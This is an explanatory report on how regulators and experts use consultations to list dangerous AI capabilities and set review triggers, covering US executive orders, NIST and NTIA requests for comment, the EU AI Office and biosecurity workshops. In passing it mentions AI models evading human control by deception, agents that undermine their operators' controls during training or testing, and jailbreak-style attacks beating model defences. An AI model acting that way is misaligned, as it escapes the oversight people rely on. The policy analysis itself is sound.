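# Stakeholder consultation as a way to identify dangerous AI capabilities and set review triggers

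## What regulators need to find out, and why they ask others

Stakeholder consultation means asking people outside an organisation for their knowledge and opinions before it makes a decision. Regulators and standards bodies use it to work out which abilities of an AI model could lead to severe harm, and when someone should examine a model for them. A stakeholder is anyone with relevant knowledge or an interest in the decision: the companies that develop the models, specialists in fields such as biology or computer security, civil society groups, other governments, and the people who would suffer the harm.

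Regulators need to identify dangerous capabilities because a legislature can require companies to manage "serious risks" long before anyone has settled what a model would have to do to pose one. On 10 November 2026 Australian ministers announced mandatory safety rules for developers of frontier AI, the most advanced models of the day. They left the definitions and thresholds to consultation and drafting, as the law firm Piper Alderman explains in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Eight days later the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks as the first gap in British regulation. The EU is further along. Its AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and adds duties for those with systemic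 risk, the Act's term for a large-scale risk specific to the most capable of them. A Code of Practice, drafted with outside participants, provides the detail.

### Capability, risk, score and threshold

A capability of concern is something an AI model can do that could enable severe harm and that a regulator, standards body or expert group has singled out for testing or oversight. One example is the ability to break into computers. A model with this ability might read the code of a widely used program, find a flaw that its maker does not know about (a "zero-day vulnerability") and write working code that exploits it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that identified thousands of such flaws across the major operating systems and web browsers.

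The risk is the harm that the ability could lead to, together with its likelihood and severity. For example, a criminal group might use the model to shut down a hospital's network. The group would have to get hold of the model, the hospital would have to be running the flawed program, and the flaw would have to be still unrepaired. A software maker with the same model could find the flaw first and fix it. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, therefore call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. Regulating the risk directly would be better in principle, and they cite earlier work that argues for this, but they see a practical difficulty. Estimates of rare or unprecedented catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and tend to produce a very broad range. A regulator needs a definite threshold, and testers can at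 least look for a capability.

A benchmark score measures a capability under one set of conditions. Suppose a model finds and exploits 70 of 100 flaws planted in test programs. With more time or better software tools, the same model might manage 85. If the flaws resembled those in real hospital systems, it might manage 40. So a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, and a high score doesn't show how much damage someone could do with it.

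A threshold is the level of a measured quantity at which a duty begins. If a rule obliges developers to submit any model that solves more than 60 of the 100 tasks, then 60 is the threshold. Whoever chose that number also decided how much danger to tolerate, which no experiment could settle. Raman and colleagues observe that capability thresholds can reflect a tolerance for risk that nobody has stated. Regulators also often set thresholds for training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, as a first filter to find the models that deserve a closer look.

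In *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump told a group of agencies to build a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The arrangement is voluntary, so crossing the threshold leads only to a request for access. The Congressional Research Service points out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order does not define "covered frontier model". The term's meaning depends entirely on a test and a number that the agencies had yet to choose.

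### Why a regulator cannot write the list alone

Regulators have to ask developers about dangerous capabilities because developers hold the test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessment of AI relies on public information, which rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Companies that give outsiders more access usually do so under private contracts, and can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors publish. In the cyber example, the developer may know for months before release that its model solves 70 tasks, while the regulator does not. If the regulator has no legal power to demand access, as the Commons committee complains is the case in the UK, it can only ask. But companies are reluctant to report a dangerous ability because doing so invites regulation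 of their own product. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for a US early-warning system, treats this reluctance as one of the main gaps in existing arrangements.

Regulators also need specialists to interpret test results. A security specialist might explain that finding a flaw is the easy part of an attack on a hospital, and that most attackers fail at moving through the network unnoticed. If so, a model that only finds flaws offers little uplift, which is how much an AI model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they already have. Only people who know the task step by step can make that judgement, but they can still misjudge the risk. A step may be hard for people only because it is tedious, which would not hold back a model running in a thousand copies. A specialist whose funding depends on a threat also has some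 reason to rate it highly. And the best answer may be one that the specialist should not put in writing because it is an information hazard, meaning true information whose publication could help someone do harm.

Neither group is well placed to notice harms that involve no attacker. Raman and colleagues held a roundtable in Berkeley before publishing a first draft in November 2024, which covered malicious use and sorted the dangers by capability. They then held a virtual workshop and took comments by email, and the version of February 2025 added other kinds of harm, including large-scale discrimination and the loss of livelihoods to automation. Consultation helped change the list, but it is less clear whose views did so, because Raman and colleagues also credit a new draft of the EU Code of Practice. The participants came from universities, companies, civil society organisations and government.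 They may speak for the people affected, but mostly are not those people. Discrimination also fits awkwardly on a list of things that models become able to do, because a hiring tool built on a mediocre model can cause this serious harm as easily as one built on a brilliant model. Affected groups know best the harms that have already reached them, and can hardly report on a model that no one has released.

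The US administration came close to relying only on its own experts for the 2026 cyber framework, though officials did talk to two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. The White House then announced on 3 August that the framework was final but, as Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, did not disclose the document or the testing metrics. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so outside experts cannot catch mistakes.

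Semafor's columnist is less worried about the secrecy, arguing that the framework gives the government a head start on offensive and defensive cyber tools, which it would want to keep private anyway. De Mooy (2026) offers a reasonable reply in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, noting that export-control rules have for decades published their thresholds, such as the bit length of an encryption key, while the assessment methods stayed classified. Her argument is stronger for publishing the threshold than for publishing the test itself, because a developer that knows the tasks can prepare its model for them. Even this administration needed the developers, but it did not involve anyone who might have contradicted them.

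### Two kinds of trigger

A list of capabilities has no effect until something prompts people to act on it, and two kinds of trigger can do that. A model review trigger is an event or threshold, such as the score of 60, that requires a developer or regulator to examine a particular model. Brundage and colleagues propose others, such as a new release or a serious incident, because a conclusion about a constantly changing system may become misleading within days or weeks. A list revision trigger is a date or event, such as an annual deadline or a successful AI-run attack on a hospital, that requires a body to reconsider its list of capabilities or its thresholds.

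A trigger for reviewing a model is easy to confuse with a trigger for revising the list, and a regulator that has only one may believe it has both. For example, a list might contain only one capability, the discovery of unknown flaws. A new model scores 70, which starts a review, and the testers notice that copies of the model divide an attack among themselves and carry it out without instructions. The testers may report this unlisted ability, but without a list revision trigger no one has to act on the report, and the next model will again be tested only for finding flaws. The agency would then be examining every powerful model, but only for the dangers of two years ago. The reverse also happens when a committee revises its list but the rules call for reviews only at release, so no model already on the market is reviewed again.

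Thresholds go out of date even when the list of abilities does not. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* explains that developers can later train an equally powerful model for far less money, and can draw new abilities out of an existing model by adding tools around it. A limit set in training compute therefore gradually stops matching the capability it once stood for. If 60-task models used to need a certain amount of compute and now need a tenth of it, the old limit will miss most of them.

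### The steps from question to list

Consultations differ a good deal in their form, but the work runs through the same steps.

1. **Framing the question.** "Which cyber abilities should worry us?" and "At what score should we require a test before release?" draw different answers from different people. A question about misuse will mostly bring back misuse.
2. **Choosing whom to ask.** The regulator may invite named specialists or open the matter to anyone who cares to reply.
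3. **Collecting the answers.** One common instrument is the request for information, a public notice in which an agency puts questions and invites written answers from anyone. Others are interviews, workshops, and expert elicitation, a structured procedure for drawing estimates from experts and combining them.
4. **Combining them into a list.** Somebody has to decide whether "finding flaws" and "writing exploits" are one entry or two, what to do when the security firms and the developers disagree, and which suggestions to drop.
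5. **Attaching triggers.** The entry becomes a test, the test gets a threshold, and the threshold starts a review.
6. **Revising.** A list revision trigger sends the body back to the first step, ideally with the results of the reviews in hand.

A mistake in one step carries into later steps but seldom affects earlier ones. If nobody from a hospital takes part in the second step, the fourth will lack what a hospital technician would have said about machines that staff cannot switch off for repairs.

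### Executive Order 14110

The first US attempt to write dangerous capabilities into a general rule for AI took the steps in a different order. President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register published it as *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Section 3(k) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as an AI model that developers train on broad data, generally with self-supervision (the model learns from the data without human labels), that has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it does, on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition gives three examples:

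- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks, through automated discovery and exploitation of flaws, against a wide range of targets;
- allowing the model to evade human control or oversight by deception or obfuscation.

A model that had the ability to help attackers met the definition even if its safeguards made it refuse. The words "such as" meant that the list was not exhaustive. But the definition contained no test and no threshold for a "serious" risk, so a developer could not determine by measurement whether its own model qualified.

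For that reason the order also needed a compute threshold, which is in section 4.2(b), separate from the definition, though accounts of the order often merge the two. The threshold was a temporary measure. Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until the Secretary of Commerce set the technical conditions. The figure was 10²³ for biological AI models, which, unlike chatbots, are trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic or protein sequences. These figures served as a mild model review trigger, since companies had to hand over their test results but did not have to run any particular test before official guidance existed.

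The results that companies had to report in the meantime did not match the definition in section 3(k) of the same document. They covered biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. They left out chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and deception, which are in the definition, and included two subjects that are not.

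Biden also ordered consultations. The Department of Energy was to consult AI laboratories, academics, civil society and outside evaluators on its tests for nuclear, biological and other threats. Homeland Security was to ask experts which types of model might help people make such weapons, and the Pentagon was to commission a biosecurity study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. Commerce was to hold a public consultation on models whose weights, the numbers that determine their output, anyone can download; the calls for comment that followed drew on this part of the order. All these consultations came after the definition. The Secretary of Commerce had to update the technical conditions "as needed on a regular basis", a list revision trigger without a date, and had to consult only other senior officials about it. The order made no such provision for the three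 capabilities.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* used the definition in June 2024 for lack of a better one, and reported that many of the experts interviewed had independently called such definitions too vague. A vague definition could lead companies to flood the government with reports to avoid liability, or to stay silent for fear that a report would fall outside legal protection. The paper proposed a longer list of capabilities, which added persuasion and autonomous planning to weapons and hacking. It drew the list from the research literature and from what governments and the leading developers already tested or planned to test, so the developers' own choices influenced the list from the start.

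The order lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as one of 78 entries in *Executive Order 14148* (Trump administration, 2025). The revocation ended the definition, the interim threshold and the duty to update it. Three days later, he ordered his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025). The statement of purpose in *Executive Order 14148* covers diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, but does not mention what AI models can do.

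## Written consultations and open calls for experts

A federal agency invited written comments for the consultation on downloadable model weights that President Biden ordered, and US agencies kept using this method after the order was revoked. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) invited comments on the security of AI agents, systems that let a model use software tools and take actions, sometimes with little or no human oversight. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issues technical guidance and does not regulate.

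### From the notice to the summary

An agency's own staff write the questions and read the answers. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists Peter Cihon, a senior adviser at CAISI, as the contact. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which summarises the replies for NIST, has five authors, including Cihon. This is not improper, but people who summarise the answers to their own questions are not well placed to notice which questions they left out.

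The notice appeared on 8 January in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* had reported it slightly earlier, from a copy released for public inspection. People who monitor the Federal Register for work learn of a request at once, but others may never see it. CAISI aimed this one at specialists, particularly inviting computer security researchers and the developers and deployers of agents.

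Respondents had 60 days, until 9 March. The 2024 consultation on model weights allowed 35 days for about forty questions. Organisations can rarely run an experiment in that time, so they mostly submit existing opinions and finished research.

CAISI accepted comments only through a government website and promised to post all relevant ones there "without change or redaction", so it warned people to leave out confidential business information. Publication lets outsiders check what the agency heard and from whom, but it also makes developers unlikely to mention dangerous test results, since competitors or criminals could read them.

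CAISI told respondents to state which questions they were answering, to make sorting easier, and picked out nine questions for anyone short of time. *NIST RFI Response*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, follows the request's numbering and gives priority to those nine. CAISI's initial view of what mattered therefore shaped the material it would later learn from.

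When a US agency makes a binding rule through public notice and comment, it must respond to significant comments. A request for information does not propose a rule, so CAISI did not have to reply to respondents or explain why it left a warning unused. NIST committed to considering every relevant comment that arrived on time, and said that the responses "may inform" its work.

### How a question limits the answers

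In its request, CAISI asked people not to send feedback on the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks, the subject that would have told it most about dangerous capabilities. It wanted to know how an attacker might hijack somebody else's agent, and how an agent might do damage by pursuing the wrong objective. If a security firm had watched an agent, on instructions, break into a test copy of a hospital network from start to finish, it would have seen a capability of concern, but its findings would have been outside the request. NIST has a separate draft guideline that covers such misuse, which may explain the exclusion.

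The request also focused on "novel" risks that come from the machine-learning model inside an agent, and set aside weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as faulty authentication. This excluded much familiar material, but also excluded respondents who believe the worst attacks will exploit old weaknesses much faster. One question covered how threats vary with the model's capability, but it was not among the nine priorities.

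The wording of a question can also produce agreement. Riggs and colleagues report that commenters widely agreed that agents present novel security threats and that these concerns are a barrier to adoption. But CAISI had asked what the unique threats to agents are, and to what extent they create barriers to adoption. Anyone who thought agents pose no new threats would have had to reject the premise of the first question, and would have been less likely to respond at all. The agreement may well be genuine, but the request was a poor way to test for it.

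The 2024 consultation risked creating information hazards because it asked for novel ways in which "state or non-state actors" could use downloadable models to create security risks, and warned that it would generally post the replies.

### The consultation on open model weights

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another agency of the Commerce Department, ran the 2024 consultation on models with widely available weights. Anyone with a model's weights can run the model on their own computers and retrain it, so the developer can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it. NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) included questions on the risks and benefits of making weights widely available, and on competition, licences and what other countries were doing.

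Two of the questions bear directly on triggers. NTIA asked whether the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations was a useful long-term measure of risk, and whether there were more robust measures. It also asked how the risks of open models compared with those of closed models and of other software and information. This second question is about marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model's weights adds beyond what people could do without them.

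NTIA received 332 comments and consulted stakeholders extensively by other means, according to its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*. It then weighed three policies: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the field while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* recommends monitoring, with the government collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on it, while keeping the option of restricting certain classes of model later.

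The consultation did not settle how large the marginal risk was. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA's admission that quantifying marginal risks and benefits "is extremely difficult". NTIA also said it could offer "relatively little insight" into future models. This finding was still useful, because an agency that has consulted widely and cannot measure a risk has some reason to collect evidence before imposing a ban.

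NTIA responded to the question about thresholds by recommending that the government develop them. The Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* lists its recommendations, which include "developing and maintaining a set of risk portfolios, indicators, and thresholds" and assessing how far open models lag behind the leading closed ones. The lag could be a good indicator. If open models usually match closed ones after a year, then a dangerous ability in a closed model gives the government about a year's warning. But the government has to decide in advance which ability counts and what it will do with the year. Without an agreed threshold, monitoring can go on indefinitely. Waiting is also riskier with open weights than with closed models, because a later restriction cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

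### Comments on a draft

An agency can also write a draft first and then ask for criticism. On 29 April 2024 NIST invited comments on four draft publications about AI safety, and it posted the submitters' names and comment dates online. The list for the draft on international standards includes trade associations such as BSA, AI safety organisations such as Control AI, and private individuals.

Comments on a draft are usually more precise than answers to an open question. A biologist can point to a sentence and say that the test it describes would miss the hardest step in making a pathogen. But people tend to comment on what the draft covers. If the drafters left out a capability, someone has to notice and then persuade staff who have already settled on a structure.

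NIST used this method for NIST AI 800-1, its guidelines on managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models. The request on agents, published in January 2026, still cited the second public draft. Comparing two drafts shows which passages the agency changed, but not whether the comments caused the changes, because staff also read new research and talk to companies between drafts, and may get new political instructions.

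### What the Johns Hopkins biosecurity experts asked for

On 4 October 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, published a request for information about chemical and biological AI models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), dated 3 December, is a fairly detailed example of how an expert body answers such a request. The Center is well qualified, but it confined its recommendations to biological models, even though the request also covered chemical ones.

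The institute had defined the models as those that help analyse, predict or generate "novel" sequences, structures or functions. The Center asked it to delete "novel", arguing that all such models learn from existing biology and that it is hard to say when a design is truly new. If the word stayed, a developer could claim that its model only recombined known sequences. The Center also pointed out that the definition covered many models that could never cause a pandemic, and urged the institute to say which ones needed safety measures.

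It proposed three grounds for examining a biological model:

- the developer's own claims indicate that the model has a capability of concern;
- the developer trained it on highly sensitive biological data;
- training took more than 10²³ operations.

Relying on developers' claims makes some sense in biology because, as the Center notes, useful and harmful abilities often overlap. A developer whose model predicts which variants of a virus will escape existing vaccines has good reason to advertise that ability, since it could help people design better vaccines. The second ground is harder to apply because it requires a way to check what went into the training data. The Center asked the institute to develop tools for that.

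The compute figure is the easiest to apply and has the weakest support. The Center says it took 10²³ from Biden's executive order, so its response is not independent support for the government's figure. In a footnote, it describes the number as the current frontier and says the government should regularly revisit it as algorithms and chips become more efficient.

Earlier that year, Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024) had written to NIST on behalf of SecureBio, a biosecurity research non-profit, in reply to an earlier request under the same order. They too started from the order's compute threshold of 10²³ operations, but suggested that standards could set capability thresholds for each type of model. One example was a tool that predicts from a genetic sequence whether a pathogen could cause a pandemic, which might spare an attacker a series of laboratory experiments. A capability threshold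 tracks the danger more closely than a compute threshold does, but it can't be applied until someone builds a test for the capability.

The Johns Hopkins Center proposed starting with the tests that developers already use to measure the ordinary scientific performance of biological models, and using some of them to look for danger. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, had done this. They compared two versions of the model, one trained without sequences related to potentially concerning viral proteins. Each version predicted how mutations would affect viral proteins, and the developers checked the predictions against laboratory measurements. The version trained without the viral data did worse on viral proteins, with no undue loss of performance on other proteins. The comparison showed that the test could detect the ability and that removing data could reduce it.

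The Center recommended extending this approach into a standard set of tests, which could draw on 217 existing laboratory datasets. It wanted the tests to first cover capabilities that pose pandemic-level dangers, and took its examples from a list that biosecurity experts had already drawn up. Tests made for chatbots would not work because they consist of plain-language questions, and biological models do not produce plain-language answers. The Center conceded that automated tests for such varied models remained a challenge, and that its starting point would not suit all of them.

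The Center's response is the strongest evidence that a written request can produce something a regulator could use. The Center corrected a definition, named a test and said where the data were, but its compute threshold depended on an executive order that President Trump revoked seven weeks later.

### What followed the request on agents

Cybersecurity Dive reported, based on the official docket, that more than 930 organisations and individuals answered CAISI's January 2026 request. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* refers to "over 80 substantive comments" in the same docket. People may disagree about what is substantive, but the gap is too wide for the larger number to be a useful measure of what CAISI learned.

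Counting comments, even substantive ones, mostly measures how common a preference is. The Technology Policy Institute found that the most frequent request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of building a new one. Amazon, Microsoft and several trade associations asked for this. Trade associations also wanted the guidance to be voluntary. TechNet, which represents technology companies, warned that premature mandates could freeze security practices before anyone knew which were best. That argument is reasonable, but repeating it in thirty letters adds no evidence for it. Two policy research organisations cited attacks that got past models' built-in defences more than 90% of the time. An agency can learn more about what AI agents can be made to do from one such result, if it holds up, than from any number of requests for flexibility.

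Commenters also raised matters that CAISI had not asked about, as the notice had invited them to do. None of CAISI's questions concerned competition between companies, but an association of app developers warned that guidance written for companies with enormous computing resources would shut out small developers.

The effect of the comments is harder to determine. The staff summary by Riggs and colleagues, published in spring 2026, reports that commenters wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. NIST had already launched an initiative on standards for agents in February, while the request was still open. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes the launch and lists three priorities: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity. People could still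 influence the initiative's content through the request, but NIST had chosen the priorities before it received all the responses.

One later decision resembles what commenters had asked for. Anthropic and Microsoft had both told CAISI that the existing federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an agent that has permission to act and then causes harm. NIST now plans to revise its main guidance on incidents and may add a section on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The comments may have influenced the details, but NIST may already have intended to make these changes. In July 2025, six months before the request for comments, the White House had asked for AI to be included in federal incident guidance. NIST had also held a workshop on the subject with more than 400 participants.

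In October 2026, NIST and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for cases where an agent acts without instruction and undermines its operator's controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists three sources for them: established incident frameworks, the experience of CAISI (renamed by then) in testing frontier models, and feedback from a task group in a NIST consortium. It does not mention the 930 comments. For this narrower problem, NIST relied on its own tests and on a group meant for organisations that build or evaluate highly capable agents.

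Consulting a smaller group can bring out more of the facts, but companies may still withhold them. In the spring of 2026, the White House Office of the National Cyber Director put questions about AI and cybersecurity directly to large technology companies. TechTarget's *News brief* reports that some hesitated to share sensitive information, so the public docket is only part of the reason companies hold back. The same report says that CAISI would evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their release. An office that can test models itself depends much less on what companies choose to disclose.

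### The EU's call for experts

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, uses written answers to decide whom to meet. The Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, announces an online workshop for January 2027 on embedded evaluations. In an embedded evaluation, independent experts get much the same access as an employee to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents, and assess systemic risks over an extended period.

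Anyone who wants to take part submits a proposal for how such evaluations should work. The AI Office selects participants based on these proposals and combines the submissions into one document, which participants can comment on before they meet. Experts can therefore read and object to each other's proposals, which seldom happens in a US docket, where most people write without having read the other comments. The chance of a place at the workshop also gives people a reason to send a more considered submission than a form letter.

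The call invites only selected applicants to comment on the combined document, so a rejected applicant has no way to point out that the staff misread a proposal or merged two incompatible ideas. The AI Office particularly welcomes people who have carried out embedded evaluations, plan to do so soon or have published proposals for them. These people know the work best, but the first topic on the agenda is what qualifications an embedded evaluator should have, and an established evaluator has an obvious interest in criteria that it already meets.

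The workshop is mainly about how to examine models. It may also cover which systemic risks embedded evaluators are best able to assess, but the call includes no request for a list of dangerous capabilities. The workshop is relevant here because written consultations cannot overcome companies' secrecy, while an embedded evaluator could see a test result that no company would post on a government website. How much of this would reach the public is undecided. The AI Office has put that on the agenda too, asking on what grounds a developer may redact or delay a report and how the report should show whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

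## How biosecurity experts draw up a list of capabilities

Biologists classified experiments by how dangerous they were long before anyone trained an AI model on genetic sequences. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) draws on that earlier work to list the abilities that developers of biological AI models should test for. Research or software is "dual-use" if it serves a good purpose but someone could also use it to do harm. Five of the eight authors work at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which had urged the US government to begin its own tests with pandemic-level dangers. The others are a legal scholar at Fordham University and two chemical engineers at Carnegie Mellon, who had co-written a study of a language model that carried out chemical research.

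### An older list as the starting point

The authors started from a May 2024 US government policy on risky life sciences research, which names two groups of experimental outcomes that call for a risk assessment. Beside each outcome, they wrote their own examples of AI abilities that could help someone reach it.

- Category 1, dual-use research of concern, has nine outcomes. An experiment could make a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent, more stable in the environment, able to infect new hosts, harder to detect, resistant to treatment or able to evade existing immunity. It could also make a toxin more poisonous or a population more susceptible.
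- Category 2, pathogens with pandemic potential, has four. Three of them repeat transmissibility, virulence and immune evasion, this time for pathogens that could cause a pandemic in people. The fourth is making, using or transferring such a pathogen, including an eradicated one.

Pannu and colleagues wanted entries to describe abilities without depending on a named pathogen, because a developer who checked a model only against listed viruses could miss its ability to give an unlisted virus the same dangerous trait. Pathogen lists do give developers a clear rule, and Pannu and colleagues would keep them for controlling access to physical samples.

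They also wanted testers to begin with abilities that could help someone create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic in people, animals or plants. Unlike a toxin, which harms only those it reaches, a virus can keep spreading. They concede that traditional biosafety pays more attention to smaller, more common accidents, but they would test for Category 2 first.

The choice of starting list affected which capabilities were included. An early version of the paper from a year before, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024), started from obstacles that the US National Academies identified in 2018 and considered which of them AI might remove. It covered changes to the human genome, the immune system and the microbes that live in the body, none of which has its own category in the published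 list. These topics seem to have dropped out because the starting list changed, which is a weak reason for a regulator to stop worrying about them.

Most of the list concerns future capabilities. In 2025 the authors knew of only one that researchers had fully achieved and validated: designing viral variants that escape immunity. Several entries are laboratory methods for quickly producing data that developers could use to train a later model, rather than abilities of a model itself. Tests of existing models would not detect these methods, so a regulator concerned about them would also have to monitor laboratories and datasets.

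### From a category to a test before release

Pannu and colleagues call the capabilities on their list generic, and a tester could not use an entry as it stands. Someone has to write a test for each type of model, decide which result counts as an unacceptable risk, and settle in advance what the developer will do if a model reaches it. The developer might leave certain data out of training, limit access to particular users, or submit the model to a government review. Pannu and colleagues want developers to disclose such requirements before they train a model, but propose no thresholds themselves, so a regulator who adopted the list would still need to set a trigger for reviewing a model.

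More than 100 people, many of them academics who build biological models, had already signed a voluntary commitment to test their models before release. The list could supply the definition of dangerous abilities that the commitment lacked. However, academics are under pressure to publish their code and weights. In a discouraging example from the 2024 preprint, one academic group kept a large class of viruses out of its model's training data and released the model openly. Within weeks, other scientists had trained it further on the missing kind of data. The developers of ESM3 had shown that leaving out data can reduce a dangerous ability, but anyone who has the data can reverse this in an open model, which is a good reason to test before release.

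It is also hard to confirm that a dangerous design works, because a laboratory would have to build the virus and so create the danger that the test is meant to prevent. The US government has therefore requested "peaceful proxy" tests, which measure the same skill on something harmless. Testers can run these safely, but somebody has to judge whether success on a proxy predicts success with a dangerous virus.

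### How a closed workshop works

Biosecurity experts do much of their consulting in closed workshops. A host invites specialists, officials and company staff, who speak on the understanding that nobody will report who said what. Several hosts have published accounts of their meetings. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Advancing Governance Models for Frontier for AIxBio* summarises a one-day meeting in Washington. Teran, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes two online working groups. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop that NTI and the research organisation RAND held alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks*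 (2026) covers a roundtable in Washington.

| Meeting | Participants | Attribution | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, November 2023 | 51, from the US and UK governments, AI companies, universities and research organisations | Not for attribution, but the host published a list of attendees | The host's own recommendations |
| Online, September and October 2024 | More than 50 across two sessions, from AI companies, universities and biosecurity organisations | The account quotes one participant without a name | Priorities for further work |
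| Paris, February 2025 | About 25, from government, industry and research institutions | The accounts credit views to participants as a group | Main themes and eight proposed actions |
| Washington, June 2025 | More than 50, from universities, industry and government | The report credits views to "several" or "many" participants | Three findings and a menu of policy options |

The published list for the closed 2023 meeting names 51 people, of whom 23 worked for the US or UK government and nine for AI companies. The agenda gave half an hour to deciding which risks were the most critical to prevent, and much of the remaining time to safety requirements and accountability. Afterwards the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wrote that it worried most about AI that could "enable, accelerate, or simplify" the creation of pandemic-capable pathogens. The same three verbs define the priority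 in the 2025 paper by Pannu and colleagues, and five of that paper's eight authors had attended the meeting. The Center states that its summary does not represent a consensus, so an outsider can't tell whether the other specialists proposed this priority, accepted it or argued against it.

Organisers can make the process a little more rigorous by collecting opinions before people meet. The Paris organisers sent out questionnaires first, according to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, a shorter account of the same event. Participants strongly supported "if-then" rules, which tie a response to a measurable result. For example, if a model passes a certain test, its developer must restrict access. NTI adds that participants saw a need for technical experts to agree on red lines, meaning abilities that pose an unacceptable biological risk. That agreement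 was left for later, as it had been in Washington.

A host can also influence the discussion through the reading it sends out. The Future of Life Institute funded the June 2025 roundtable and organised it jointly with the Federation of American Scientists. Participants received three papers to read beforehand, and a member of the institute's staff wrote the first, on how to think about the risks. That paper is fairly balanced and mentions studies that found little uplift, but it still meant that the opening paper came from an organisation with a known position.

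Similar conclusions from two workshops are weaker evidence when their participants overlap. Sella Nevo of RAND took part in the 2023 Washington workshop and co-chaired the Paris one. The published affiliations of the Washington participants are all American or British, and the Paris participants came from advanced industrial economies. Confidential meetings can include people from a wider range of countries. IAP, a network of science academies, held a biosecurity meeting in Trieste under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear without revealing who said it (IAP, 2024). The meeting's vice-chairs and rapporteurs came from institutions in countries including Uganda, Trinidad and Tobago, Iran and Argentina.

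Confidentiality brings in people who would be unlikely to write candidly to a public docket, such as company staff and security officials. But when a report attributes a view to "several participants", that could mean three people out of fifty, and readers cannot find out who they were or what they knew. Publication is also slow. The report on the June 2025 roundtable came out seven months after the meeting. At the roundtable, one participant pointed out that the research then guiding policy had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022.

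### Chatbots for novices and design tools for experts

Participants in that roundtable broadly agreed that AI could increase biological risk in two ways. Chatbots may make harmful work easier for people with little training, and specialised design tools may extend what a skilled team can do. The groups differ over which to examine first. Participants in the 2023 Washington meeting concentrated on chatbots and said little about design tools. Pannu and colleagues wrote mainly about models trained on biological data, partly because the few published safety studies had mostly tested chatbots. NTI set up a separate working group for design tools.

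Regulators have to handle chatbots and design tools differently. A handful of companies run the leading chatbots and can monitor their users, while university groups build many of the design tools and often give them away.

Separate lists for chatbots and design tools could omit what the two can do together. Suppose a design tool could help make a virus more dangerous, but only a trained specialist can operate it. The tool's reviewers might decide that few people could misuse it, and a chatbot's reviewers might find that the chatbot cannot design anything by itself. Both products could pass their reviews, yet an AI agent could then pick the tool, prepare its inputs and interpret its output for someone with no training.

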